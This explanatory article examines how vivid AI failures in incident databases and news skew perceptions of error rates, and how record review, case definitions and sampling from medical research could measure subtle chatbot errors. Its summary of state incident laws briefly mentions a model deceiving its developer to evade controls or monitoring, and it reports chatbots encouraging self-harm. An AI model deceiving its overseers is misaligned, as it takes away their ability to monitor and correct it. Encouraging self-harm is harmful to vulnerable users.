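# How salient AI failures can draw attention from more frequent subtle errors, and how to measure those errors

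## Why the failures people notice are a poor guide to how often AI errs

A *salient failure* is an AI mistake that people readily notice, remember and report. A *subtle error* is one that the person receiving the output is unlikely to notice at the time. Both terms apply regardless of how much harm the mistake does. Journalists and the people who keep public databases of AI incidents mostly collect salient failures, because those are the ones that reach them. Measuring how often a system errs instead requires the *base rate*, which is the share of all uses, in a stated population and period, that contain an error of a stated kind. Calculating it requires a count of the errors and a count of the uses in which the error could have occurred, called the *exposure*. Doctors had the same problem with wrong diagnoses and developed ways of counting errors that nobody had complained about.

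A student who uses a chatbot for homework might ask for a summary of an article and get back "This paper is not a paper is not a paper", followed by thanks in Spanish. The same student might ask about a public figure for an essay and get a false statement. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote both cases for the survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, as two of 24 scenarios of AI failure. They modelled the gibberish on an entry in a repository of AI incidents. They cite no such entry for the false statement, and a student who believed it would have had nothing to report.

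Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a database receives 50 reports of gibberish and 5 of false statements in a month when people use the chatbot ten million times. The expected number of reports follows from three quantities:

reports = exposure × base rate × chance that someone reports the error

Only the number of reports is public. If one in ten users who see gibberish report it, the 50 reports represent 500 cases. If one in ten also report false statements, the 5 reports of those represent 50 cases. If only one in 100,000 do, they represent 500,000 cases, or one use in twenty. The database would contain the same reports in both scenarios, so it can't show whether false statements are ten times rarer than gibberish or a thousand times more common.

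### Frequency, severity and noticeability

Discussions of AI failures tend to conflate severity, noticeability and frequency. Severity is how much harm an error does, noticeability is how likely the person receiving the output is to see the error, and frequency is how often the error happens for a given exposure. Severe and mild errors can each be easy or hard to notice, as some of the survey's scenarios illustrate, though Li and colleagues did not sort them this way.

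| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | The owner of a dog with diarrhoea asks for advice, and the chatbot recommends euthanasia and lists clinics | A cook asks for a nut-free recipe for an allergic friend, and the recipe includes a cereal that contains nuts, with no warning |
| **Minor** | A quiz host asks for African countries beginning with K, and the chatbot answers that there are none | A student asks about a public figure, and the chatbot gets a detail wrong |

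The cook has no reason to doubt the recipe, and if the friend falls ill, the cook may well blame something else. In medicine, even fatal errors can go unnoticed. When doctors miss a disease that kills the patient and nobody orders an autopsy, the wrong diagnosis goes onto the death certificate.

The table omits frequency because it applies to a class of errors rather than a single case. Errors in any of the four boxes could happen once in ten uses or once in ten million, which makes eight combinations, and examples alone can't show which one applies. Whether frequent errors deserve more attention than rare ones is a separate question that depends on all three properties.

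### The availability heuristic

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. It works fairly well because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes some things easier to recall.

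In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third. But words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the letters. For each letter, the median estimate was that the first position was twice as common.

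In another experiment they played recordings of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to recall the names wrote down an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Everyone had heard every name, so the misjudgment came from memory alone. Users of AI have a further disadvantage, because they cannot remember subtle errors they never noticed.

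### Causes of death, in the mind and in the newspaper

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested the question on 41 causes of death in the United States, for which official statistics existed. For one experiment, they recruited 74 people through a campus newspaper at the University of Oregon. They told 40 of them that motor accidents kill 50,000 people a year, told the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000, and asked everyone to estimate the remaining 40 causes. They also counted the deaths reported in the local daily paper over 184 days, in alternate months of 1975. The estimates below come from the group given the motor-accident figure and are geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the influence of extreme answers.

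| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year | Deaths reported in the local paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 111 |

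The respondents' estimates generally rose with the true figures. But they estimated that accidents kill slightly more people than disease, when disease kills 15 times as many, and that floods kill more than asthma, when asthma kills nine times as many. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes of death.

The homicide row needs careful reading because people underestimated homicide too. Respondents tended to guess too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, whether or not the cause was dramatic. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to that pattern and measured how far each cause departed from it. The estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicted, and the estimate for diabetes was about a third of what it predicted.

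Explaining this bias to people did not improve their estimates. In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with those participants' average answers, and asked for better ones. They told 29 people how publicity and memorability distort such judgements, and gave another 27 no explanation. On average, 53.8% of the instructed group moved closer to the truth on a given pair, against 52.4% of the others. Someone estimating how often AI errs therefore can't count on correcting for vivid failures just by knowing that they distort judgement.

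Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed up in 1979 by studying two newspapers on opposite coasts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases took about 16 times as many lives as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, which got about three times as many articles. With true frequency held constant, people's estimates of how often each cause killed correlated at .89 and .85 with the number of deaths reported in the two papers. Slovic and colleagues were cautious about inferring cause and effect, since editors may also print what readers already think important.

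These findings became a textbook staple, but the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later replications, from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people's own estimates showed a matching distortion only in the original American data. With the three sets pooled, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by a factor of about seven. The number of deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur compared rank orders, which can miss finer distortions, so the question remains open.

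Skewed coverage matters for AI because anyone who estimates error rates from incident reports or news relies on it directly, and the skew is still large. According to *What do we die of?* (2025), a short article in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, heart disease accounts for 29% of American deaths and 4.1% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of death, while terrorism accounts for less than 0.001% of deaths and 18% of the coverage. Knowing how people around them died may have kept people's judgements more accurate in Pachur's data, but they have much less of this knowledge about AI errors. People generally know when a friend has died of a stroke, but not how many wrong answers their friends have accepted from a chatbot.

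### Which AI failures people see

Li and colleagues used their scenarios to find out which generative AI failures people are aware of. In August 2025 they surveyed 960 people in the United States online, nearly all of whom used generative AI tools. Each person got one scenario. About half read only what the AI was used for, such as summarising articles for homework, and had to come up with something that could go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong and rated how likely something similar was in real life.

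When people came up with failures themselves, they most often named poor or unsatisfactory output (27.8% of answers) and hallucination, meaning invented content presented as fact (26.7%). Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. But when rating likelihood, people generally rated misuse by humans as more likely than faults in the output. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays rated it very likely, while only one person gave that rating to the gibberish summary. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain this, since failures of use also dominate publicly reported incidents.

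These findings don't show how often chatbots err, because nobody in the study checked a chatbot's output for accuracy. Participants judged imagined cases, with about twenty people for each version of a scenario, and many of the scenarios came from the incident repositories whose coverage is in doubt. The sample was also unusual, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Most important, a respondent could name hallucination as a risk and still have believed many false statements from a chatbot.

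### Why medicine is a useful model

The US Institute of Medicine defines a *diagnostic error* as a failure to reach an "accurate and timely explanation" of a patient's health problem, or to tell the patient that explanation. Other definitions are in use, and *Framing diagnostic error* (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024) distinguishes two ideas that run through them. An error can be a departure from the truth, or from what a doctor could reasonably have concluded from the information available at that stage. A doctor who misses a tumour too small for any scan to detect has made an error only in the first sense.

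Hunter and colleagues write that estimates for the United States run from 40,000 to 4 million diagnostic errors a year, depending on the definition. They also cite an estimate of 7 million patients a year for emergency departments alone, which is above that range.

Chatbot answers are hard to audit for many of the same reasons as medical diagnoses. Diagnostic errors often go unnoticed, because a patient who recovers anyway has no reason to complain, and a wrong diagnosis is harder to spot when several doctors agree on it. The correct diagnosis tends to become clear only after the disease has progressed. Experts also disagree, particularly early on, when no test can confirm a diagnosis and much depends on the doctor's experience.

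Counting complaints also gives a skewed picture of medical error. Patients who suffered serious harm are more likely to file malpractice claims, so a researcher who works from claims sees mainly the severe cases. Hospitals' own reporting systems have gaps as well. The emergency-department estimate that Hunter and colleagues cite gives an idea of how many errors these sources can miss. It puts some diagnostic error in 5.7% of visits and serious preventable harm in 0.3% of patients, or roughly one case of serious harm for every nineteen errors.

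Researchers who wanted to know the error rate had to look for errors themselves. In record review, experts examine a sample of past cases, whether or not anyone complained. A second reader judges a case without seeing the first judgement, and if the two readers differ, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. In an autopsy comparison, pathologists compare the diagnosis doctors made in life with what they find in the body. According to Hunter and colleagues, as many as a quarter of autopsies historically revealed a major diagnostic error, and a tenth revealed an error that contributed directly to the death, though the rate has since fallen.

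The comparison between doctors and AI is weak in some places. Doctors share training and habits, but each makes many mistakes that another would not. A single model may be used millions of times, and if it gives the wrong dose for a drug, it may give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks. A sample of a thousand conversations might then contain that error forty times or not at all, depending on what people asked about. A tester also learns much less about the system from forty copies of one error than from forty different errors. However, a tester can ask the same model the same question again, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness.

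Models also change faster than hospitals. Hunter and colleagues cite a teaching hospital where diagnostic errors at autopsy fell by 23% over 30 years. That was slow enough for one year's rate to be a fair guide to the next. AI developers replace their models within months, so an estimate may describe a version that few people still use by the time reviewers finish it.

Access is the most practical obstacle. Hospitals keep a record of every patient, and researchers can get permission to read a sample of those records. Chatbot conversation logs are generally held by the company that runs the chatbot, and outside researchers usually have no way to sample them.

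## Measuring what incident reports leave out

Outsiders who can't sample a company's conversation logs have to work mostly from public records of AI failures. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on people submitting articles, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles automatically from the news. An error has to meet several conditions to be included in either one, and a subtle error can fail to meet any of them.

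### From an error to a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into six stages. The table applies them to the cook who asked a chatbot for a nut-free recipe and got one with nuts. The examples in the last column are illustrations that don't come from the paper.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the recipe error could drop out |
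|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could detect it | The guest skips that dish |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | The guest blames a dirty pan |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The cook has deleted the chat |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The cook is too embarrassed to tell anyone |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a small local paper |
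| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors decide that the article is too vague |

The chance that an error gets into the database is the product of its chances at each stage:

chance of entry = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the share of errors that pass a stage, out of those that passed all the earlier ones. Because these shares multiply, moderate differences at each stage become very large by the end. If 89% of one kind of error passes each of the six stages, about half of those errors reach the database, since 0.89⁶ is about 0.5. If only 10% of another kind passes each stage, one in a million reaches it. An error of the first kind is about nine times as likely to pass each stage and about 500,000 times as likely to reach the database.

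Those two rates alone can make the less common of two errors look more common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people use a chatbot one billion times, and that type A is a salient failure and type B is a subtle error.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 uses | 2 in 100 uses |
| Errors | 10,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Chance of a report | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Reports | 5,000 | 20 |

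Type B errors are 2,000 times as common as type A errors, but type A errors produce 250 times as many reports, so anyone who ranked the two by reports would get the order wrong. Encouraging people to report more would correct the ranking only if they reported more than one in 4,000 type B errors, which is over 250 times the rate in the example.

### How the databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. Contributors mostly submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, and editors decide whether each one describes a distinct incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database in 2026 and found that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a fairly small group happens to read.

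Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and their 4,743 attached articles, almost all in English. One prolific contributor told them that the search for more articles on an incident ended when new ones stopped being interesting or time ran out. They also warn that the prominence of police technology may be an artefact of a small team of editors submitting many of the articles. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire.

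The OECD automates most of this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events each day concern AI. Language models then sort them into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. The OECD gives two different averages, 10 and 30, for the number of incidents and hazards that remain each day. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

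New articles can join an existing entry for only four days. A later article about the same event will probably become a separate entry, so a death that returns to the news when the family sues may count twice. Failures can also be undercounted. If a model gives 10,000 people the same wrong drug dose, that could count as one incident or 10,000, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count such repeated failures among unsettled questions.

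The choice of database can therefore considerably change how common a type of incident appears. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a third repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor has roughly ten times as many entries overall as the AI Incident Database, but it supplied 24 times as many of the incidents involving children.

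The two databases share many biases, since both depend on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues write that an incident is most likely to be recorded if the harm is sudden, dramatic, new and plainly due to AI, and if the victims speak English and have the resources to make themselves heard. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company has to respond. Slow, diffuse harm is least likely to be recorded. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone noticing the pattern.

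The incidents that Richards and colleagues studied fit this description. They include 41 Tesla crashes and 44 scams or attempted scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes. Crashes and scams tend to leave evidence that something went wrong, such as a wrecked car or an emptied bank account, but most wrong answers from a chatbot don't.

Journalists' interests also change over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that coverage of accidents with robots fell sharply after 2018, while reports about ChatGPT surged in 2023. The AI Incident Database received fewer reports in 2022, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to data collection rather than to fewer incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly describes its results as rising, intermittent and declining shares of media coverage.

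### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure how much the databases miss for one kind of failure. They asked in how many conversations someone in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, only six described what happened to a particular person. Three were about safety tests, and three were broader stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

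To estimate the true number, Mengesha and colleagues applied two figures published by OpenAI to an estimate of all American chatbot users. The first was that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The second was how often successive models gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations of this kind.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
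|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Relevant conversations (the exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. The share of conversations that were harmful fell by almost half, because total use grew faster. Someone who saw only the database might well have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

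The estimates are rough and may well be too high. OpenAI's figures for undesirable answers describe challenging conversations, but Mengesha and colleagues applied them to every conversation with signs of suicidal intent. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and a conversation that lasted weeks could count more than once. Their simulation, which allowed for errors of this sort, gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. The gap between harm and database entries is much less sensitive to these problems. Even if the figure for 2024 is a hundred times too high, there would still have been 24,000 harmful conversations and only two entries.

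### What hospital staff report

Hospitals allow a better test, because researchers can examine the same patients' records and find the cases that nobody reported. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues did this for *adverse events*, meaning injuries that medical care caused or contributed to. They randomly sampled 795 records of adult stays in October 2004 at three large American hospitals, all of which had well-established safety programmes.

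The study compared three ways of finding adverse events in hospitals. The first was voluntary reporting by staff. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of federal measures based on the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a form of record review that starts from clues such as a dose of an antidote. Together the three methods found 393 adverse events.

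| Severity | Trigger tool | Safety indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm that needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| More serious harm, short of death | 146 | 8 | 4 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for 1% of the events, the indicators for 9% and the trigger tool for 90%. Staff had reported none of the eight fatal events and none of the 14 events in the category just below death. However, if staff normally reported a quarter of fatal events, they would still report none of a group of eight about one time in ten. The study therefore rules out that staff reliably report deaths, but they may still report a larger share of deaths than of milder injuries.

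Three methods applied to the same patients would normally find some of the same events, yet the three counts add up exactly to 393. Perhaps nothing overlapped, or Classen and colleagues counted shared events twice, or they credited each event to a single method. The number of deaths is some evidence of double counting, because the study counts eight fatal events, but its mortality figures show that only about six patients with adverse events died.

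Double counting would barely affect the main result, because voluntary reports would still cover only 4 of at least 354 events. Crediting shared events to the trigger tool alone would be more serious, because it would understate how many events voluntary reports caught. A separate check at one of the hospitals makes that error less likely. Doctors there reviewed all records on the sampled patients, including those from outside the hospital stay, and identified the patients who had suffered an adverse event. The trigger tool had found 94.9% of these patients, the indicators 5.8% and voluntary reports none.

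Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. This broad definition partly explains why they found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions, while two earlier American studies with narrower definitions had found 3.9% and 2.7%. It also measures harm rather than error, so it would include a side effect of a correctly chosen drug but not a wrong prescription that did not injure the patient.

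All of them also had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool and paid for part of the study. These ties are a reason for caution about the tool's success rate, but they matter less for the number of voluntary reports, which hospital staff had filed for their own purposes.

Reports can also give a misleading picture of which errors are common. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) sorted problems from three sources at a 700-bed academic hospital in the Netherlands into the same categories. The sources were 736 incident reports from staff and 235 complaints from patients, all from 2007, and a hospital committee's review of the charts of all 744 patients who died there in 2008. The committee found avoidable adverse events in 44 of those cases.

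Diagnostic problems made up 0.8% of the items in staff reports, 9.7% of those in patient complaints and 16% of those in the charts. A year of staff reports from a large hospital contained about seven diagnostic problems, while the charts of 44 patients contained about eight. De Feijter and colleagues suggest that doctors who discover they made a wrong diagnosis may see no point in reporting it, and that others may never discover the error.

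The comparison has limits. The charts came from a different year and only from patients who had died, who were probably sicker than most. The records were anonymous, so nobody could tell whether the same case appeared in two sources. The charts yielded only 51 items, so one more or one fewer would change the share by two percentage points. The percentages describe the mix of problems within each source, not how often they happened per patient. But these limits alone can't easily explain a twentyfold difference, which fits with how rarely a wrong diagnosis is obvious at the time.

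Chatbot users are unlikely to report errors more reliably than hospital staff do. A nurse who sees a patient fall knows that it was an incident and where to report it, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer from a chatbot usually doesn't realize it's wrong or know where to report it.

### What the law requires companies to report

Several recent laws oblige AI companies to report incidents to the authorities, but they cover few subtle errors. The European Union's AI Act has the widest definition. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

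- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving systems it classes as high-risk or general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. For high-risk systems, the deadline is 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities are not required to combine these reports or share them with the public.

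California's law is narrower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
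- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

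The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also uses the term, and its definitions closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's legal summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, as does Illinois, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours for some urgent cases.

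If a chatbot told thousands of people the wrong dose of a drug, the state laws would not normally require a report, even if some of those people died, because an ordinary mistake fits none of the four descriptions. In the EU, a death caused by the error could count as a serious incident if the Act covered the chatbot. A false statement in a student's essay would almost never qualify under any of these laws.

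A company can report an incident covered by these laws only if it knows about it. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The laws do much less to help companies detect incidents than to make them disclose the ones they know about. Companies' automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them.

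Outside researchers will see little of what companies report, because California and New York exempt individual reports from their public-records laws. Each state must instead produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### What incident reports are good for

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, even without an estimate of its rate. The number of genuine, distinct cases on record also sets a minimum for the total number of failures. Details in the reports help reviewers decide what to look for in a sample of ordinary conversations.

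Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database is most useful for studying how people respond to failures. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates, the articles attached to the incident let readers follow what parents, the school, the police and legislators did next. The database is much less useful for learning about technical causes. Its editors tagged 163 articles as official responses from the companies or people responsible, but 97% of these did not meet the database's own definition of a response.

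Counts of reports can reveal a trend if the chance that an error is reported stays constant. In the worked example, a rise from 20 to 40 reports of type B errors would then mean that the number of those errors had doubled. But a famous case can make users and journalists more alert to similar ones, so reports could rise even if errors did not. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about reporting itself, such as a review of records from before and after the publicity.

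Reports are also more practical than random sampling for finding very rare failures. A random sample of 1,000 uses from the worked example would contain about 20 type B errors, enough for a rough estimate of their base rate. It would have only a 1% chance of containing a type A failure, while the database would hold 5,000 of them.

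## Defining an error and drawing the sample

A random sample shows how common an error is only if all reviewers count the same things. Researchers therefore start with a *case definition*, a written rule for what counts as an error. They need to write it before anyone reads the sample, because reviewers who adjust the rule as they go can push the measured error rate towards what they expected to find.

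### Wrong answers and missed opportunities

The simplest rule is to count every answer that turns out to be wrong. Suppose someone with kidney disease asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to take but doesn't mention the disease. The chatbot gives the standard adult dose, which is too much for this person. A reviewer who later learned about the disease would count an error, even though nothing in the conversation suggested that the person had it.

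Many researchers who study diagnosis use a narrower rule. Cheraghi-Sohi, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, count an error only if there is evidence of a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Their definition has three parts:

- Something different could have been done to reach the right diagnosis earlier.
- Reviewers judge each step by the evidence at that point, since a diagnosis develops over time.
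- The doctor, the wider team, the health system or the patient may have missed the opportunity, so the doctor need not be at fault.

Under this rule, the painkiller answer is an error only if the chatbot should have asked about kidney disease or warned about it. The case definition has to specify this in advance, for instance by requiring every answer about a dose to name the main groups who need less. It also has to specify whether the information available to the chatbot includes only the conversation or also anything it could have looked up.

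The better rule depends on who will use the error rate. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often it is wrong, whatever the reason, while a developer looking for faults to fix learns more from missed opportunities. Reviewers can record both judgements for each case with little extra work. However, the missed-opportunity rule is more prone to hindsight bias, because a reviewer who knows how a case ended may think the early signs were clearer than they were.

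Some studies use a rule in between. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, compared emergency and discharge diagnoses for 515 patients at a Swiss hospital. They counted a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis as a discrepancy only if emergency doctors could reasonably have identified the condition at the time. The discrepancy rate was 10.1%. They avoided the word "error" because a diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake.

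### How to score doubtful cases

Reviewers often can't be certain whether someone missed an opportunity. The Revised Safer Dx Instrument is a 13-item questionnaire designed to make these judgements more consistent. *Recommendations for using the Revised Safer Dx Instrument* (Singh, Khanna and colleagues, 2019) explains it. Reviewers rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first twelve items cover the diagnostic process, such as taking the patient's history and ordering tests. The thirteenth is an overall judgement of whether there was a missed opportunity, which researchers use to classify the case.

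The original version had a six-point scale, so reviewers had to lean one way or the other. The seventh point added a neutral option, according to *Revised Safer Diagnosis (Safer Dx) Instrument* (2022), a page from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. Studies treat the middle of the scale differently. The table compares the Japanese study *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022), which followed the recommended cut-offs, with the Swiss study *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026).

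| Score on item 13 | Kawamura and colleagues | Marx and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Error | Error |
| 4 | Unresolved | Unsure |
| 3 | No error | Unsure |
| 1 or 2 | No error | No error |

Kawamura and colleagues reviewed 146 patients who were unexpectedly admitted to hospital within 14 days of an outpatient visit. The first two reviewers agreed on an error in 9 cases and on no error in 123. In the other 14, they disagreed or at least one of them gave a rating of 4. A third reviewer settled 11 of these and a discussion settled the last three, bringing the total to 16 errors, or 11.0%. Counting only the first nine would have given a rate of 6.2%, and counting all 14 unresolved cases as well would have given 15.8%.

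Marx and colleagues had only two cases out of 347 that both reviewers rated as unsure. They write that both became "no error" after discussion, but their total of 52 errors adds up only if the two are counted as errors. Counting them raises the error rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%. When more cases are in doubt, it is safest to publish both rates.

The questionnaire is not perfectly accurate either. In a test of the original version on 389 primary-care records, it classified 84% correctly. As of 2022, AHRQ knew of no published validation of the revised version.

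### A record review in English general practice

Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, applied the missed-opportunity rule to ordinary consultations with family doctors. They recruited 21 practices in North West England and randomly selected 100 adult consultations at each from 2013 and 2014. To even out seasonal illnesses, they drew 25 from each of four weeks spaced 13 weeks apart.

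Two trained family doctors independently read the notes for each consultation, normally from three months before it to nine months after. They graded missed opportunities by the strength of the documented evidence, as possible (little or none), likely (some) or certain (compelling). If either doctor suspected a missed opportunity, they reviewed the case together and counted it only if both agreed that one was at least possible.

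They found 89 missed opportunities in 2,057 consultations, or 4.3%. The same review gives quite different rates with other definitions or denominators:

| What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 89 missed opportunities that both reviewers accepted | All 2,057 consultations | 4.3% |
| The same 89 | 1,199 consultations with a new diagnosis | 7.4% |
| 105 that at least one reviewer accepted | All 2,057 consultations | 5.1% |
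| 32 that both reviewers rated likely or certain | All 2,057 consultations | 1.6% |
| 33 with moderate or severe harm | All 2,057 consultations | 1.6% |

The 7.4% is the better guide to how often diagnosis goes wrong, because a doctor who only renews a prescription has no new diagnosis to miss. The 4.3% is more useful for estimating the national total. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues calculate that the roughly 340 million consultations a year could include up to 15 million missed opportunities.

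The reviewers judged that 37% of the missed opportunities caused moderate or severe avoidable harm, such as prolonged distress or a preventable hospital admission. Another 53% caused mild harm, mostly inconvenience. When the two reviewers differed on severity, the study used the higher rating, which raises the share of serious harm. But it excluded patients with less than nine months of later records, so it would have missed people who died soon after a wrong diagnosis.

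### From a worry to a countable question

"The chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines" is too vague to count. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe) for making such worries precise. The question takes the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?", as in the example below.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between a chatbot and adults in the UK |
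| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user asks how much of a medicine to take |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot gives a dose above the maximum on the official leaflet |
| Timeframe | The period of observation | One calendar month |

The full question is then in how many conversations per month a UK adult asks how much of a medicine to take and the chatbot gives a dose above the leaflet's maximum. The case definition still has to cover details, such as whether to count a conversation in which the chatbot gives a wrong dose and corrects it two messages later.

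The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure, which a company can estimate by sampling its logs. If 60 of 2,000 randomly selected conversations are about doses, then roughly 3% of all conversations are, or 300,000 out of ten million. Reviewers who sample only conversations about doses can estimate the error rate without knowing how many such conversations there are, but they need that number to estimate how many people received a wrong dose.

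Outsiders usually have to estimate exposure from other figures. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, about 850 million in December 2025. They took the 18% who were in the United States and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to include other chatbots, which gave about 243 million people. Applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to that total gives roughly 365,000 people a week with signs of suicidal intent.

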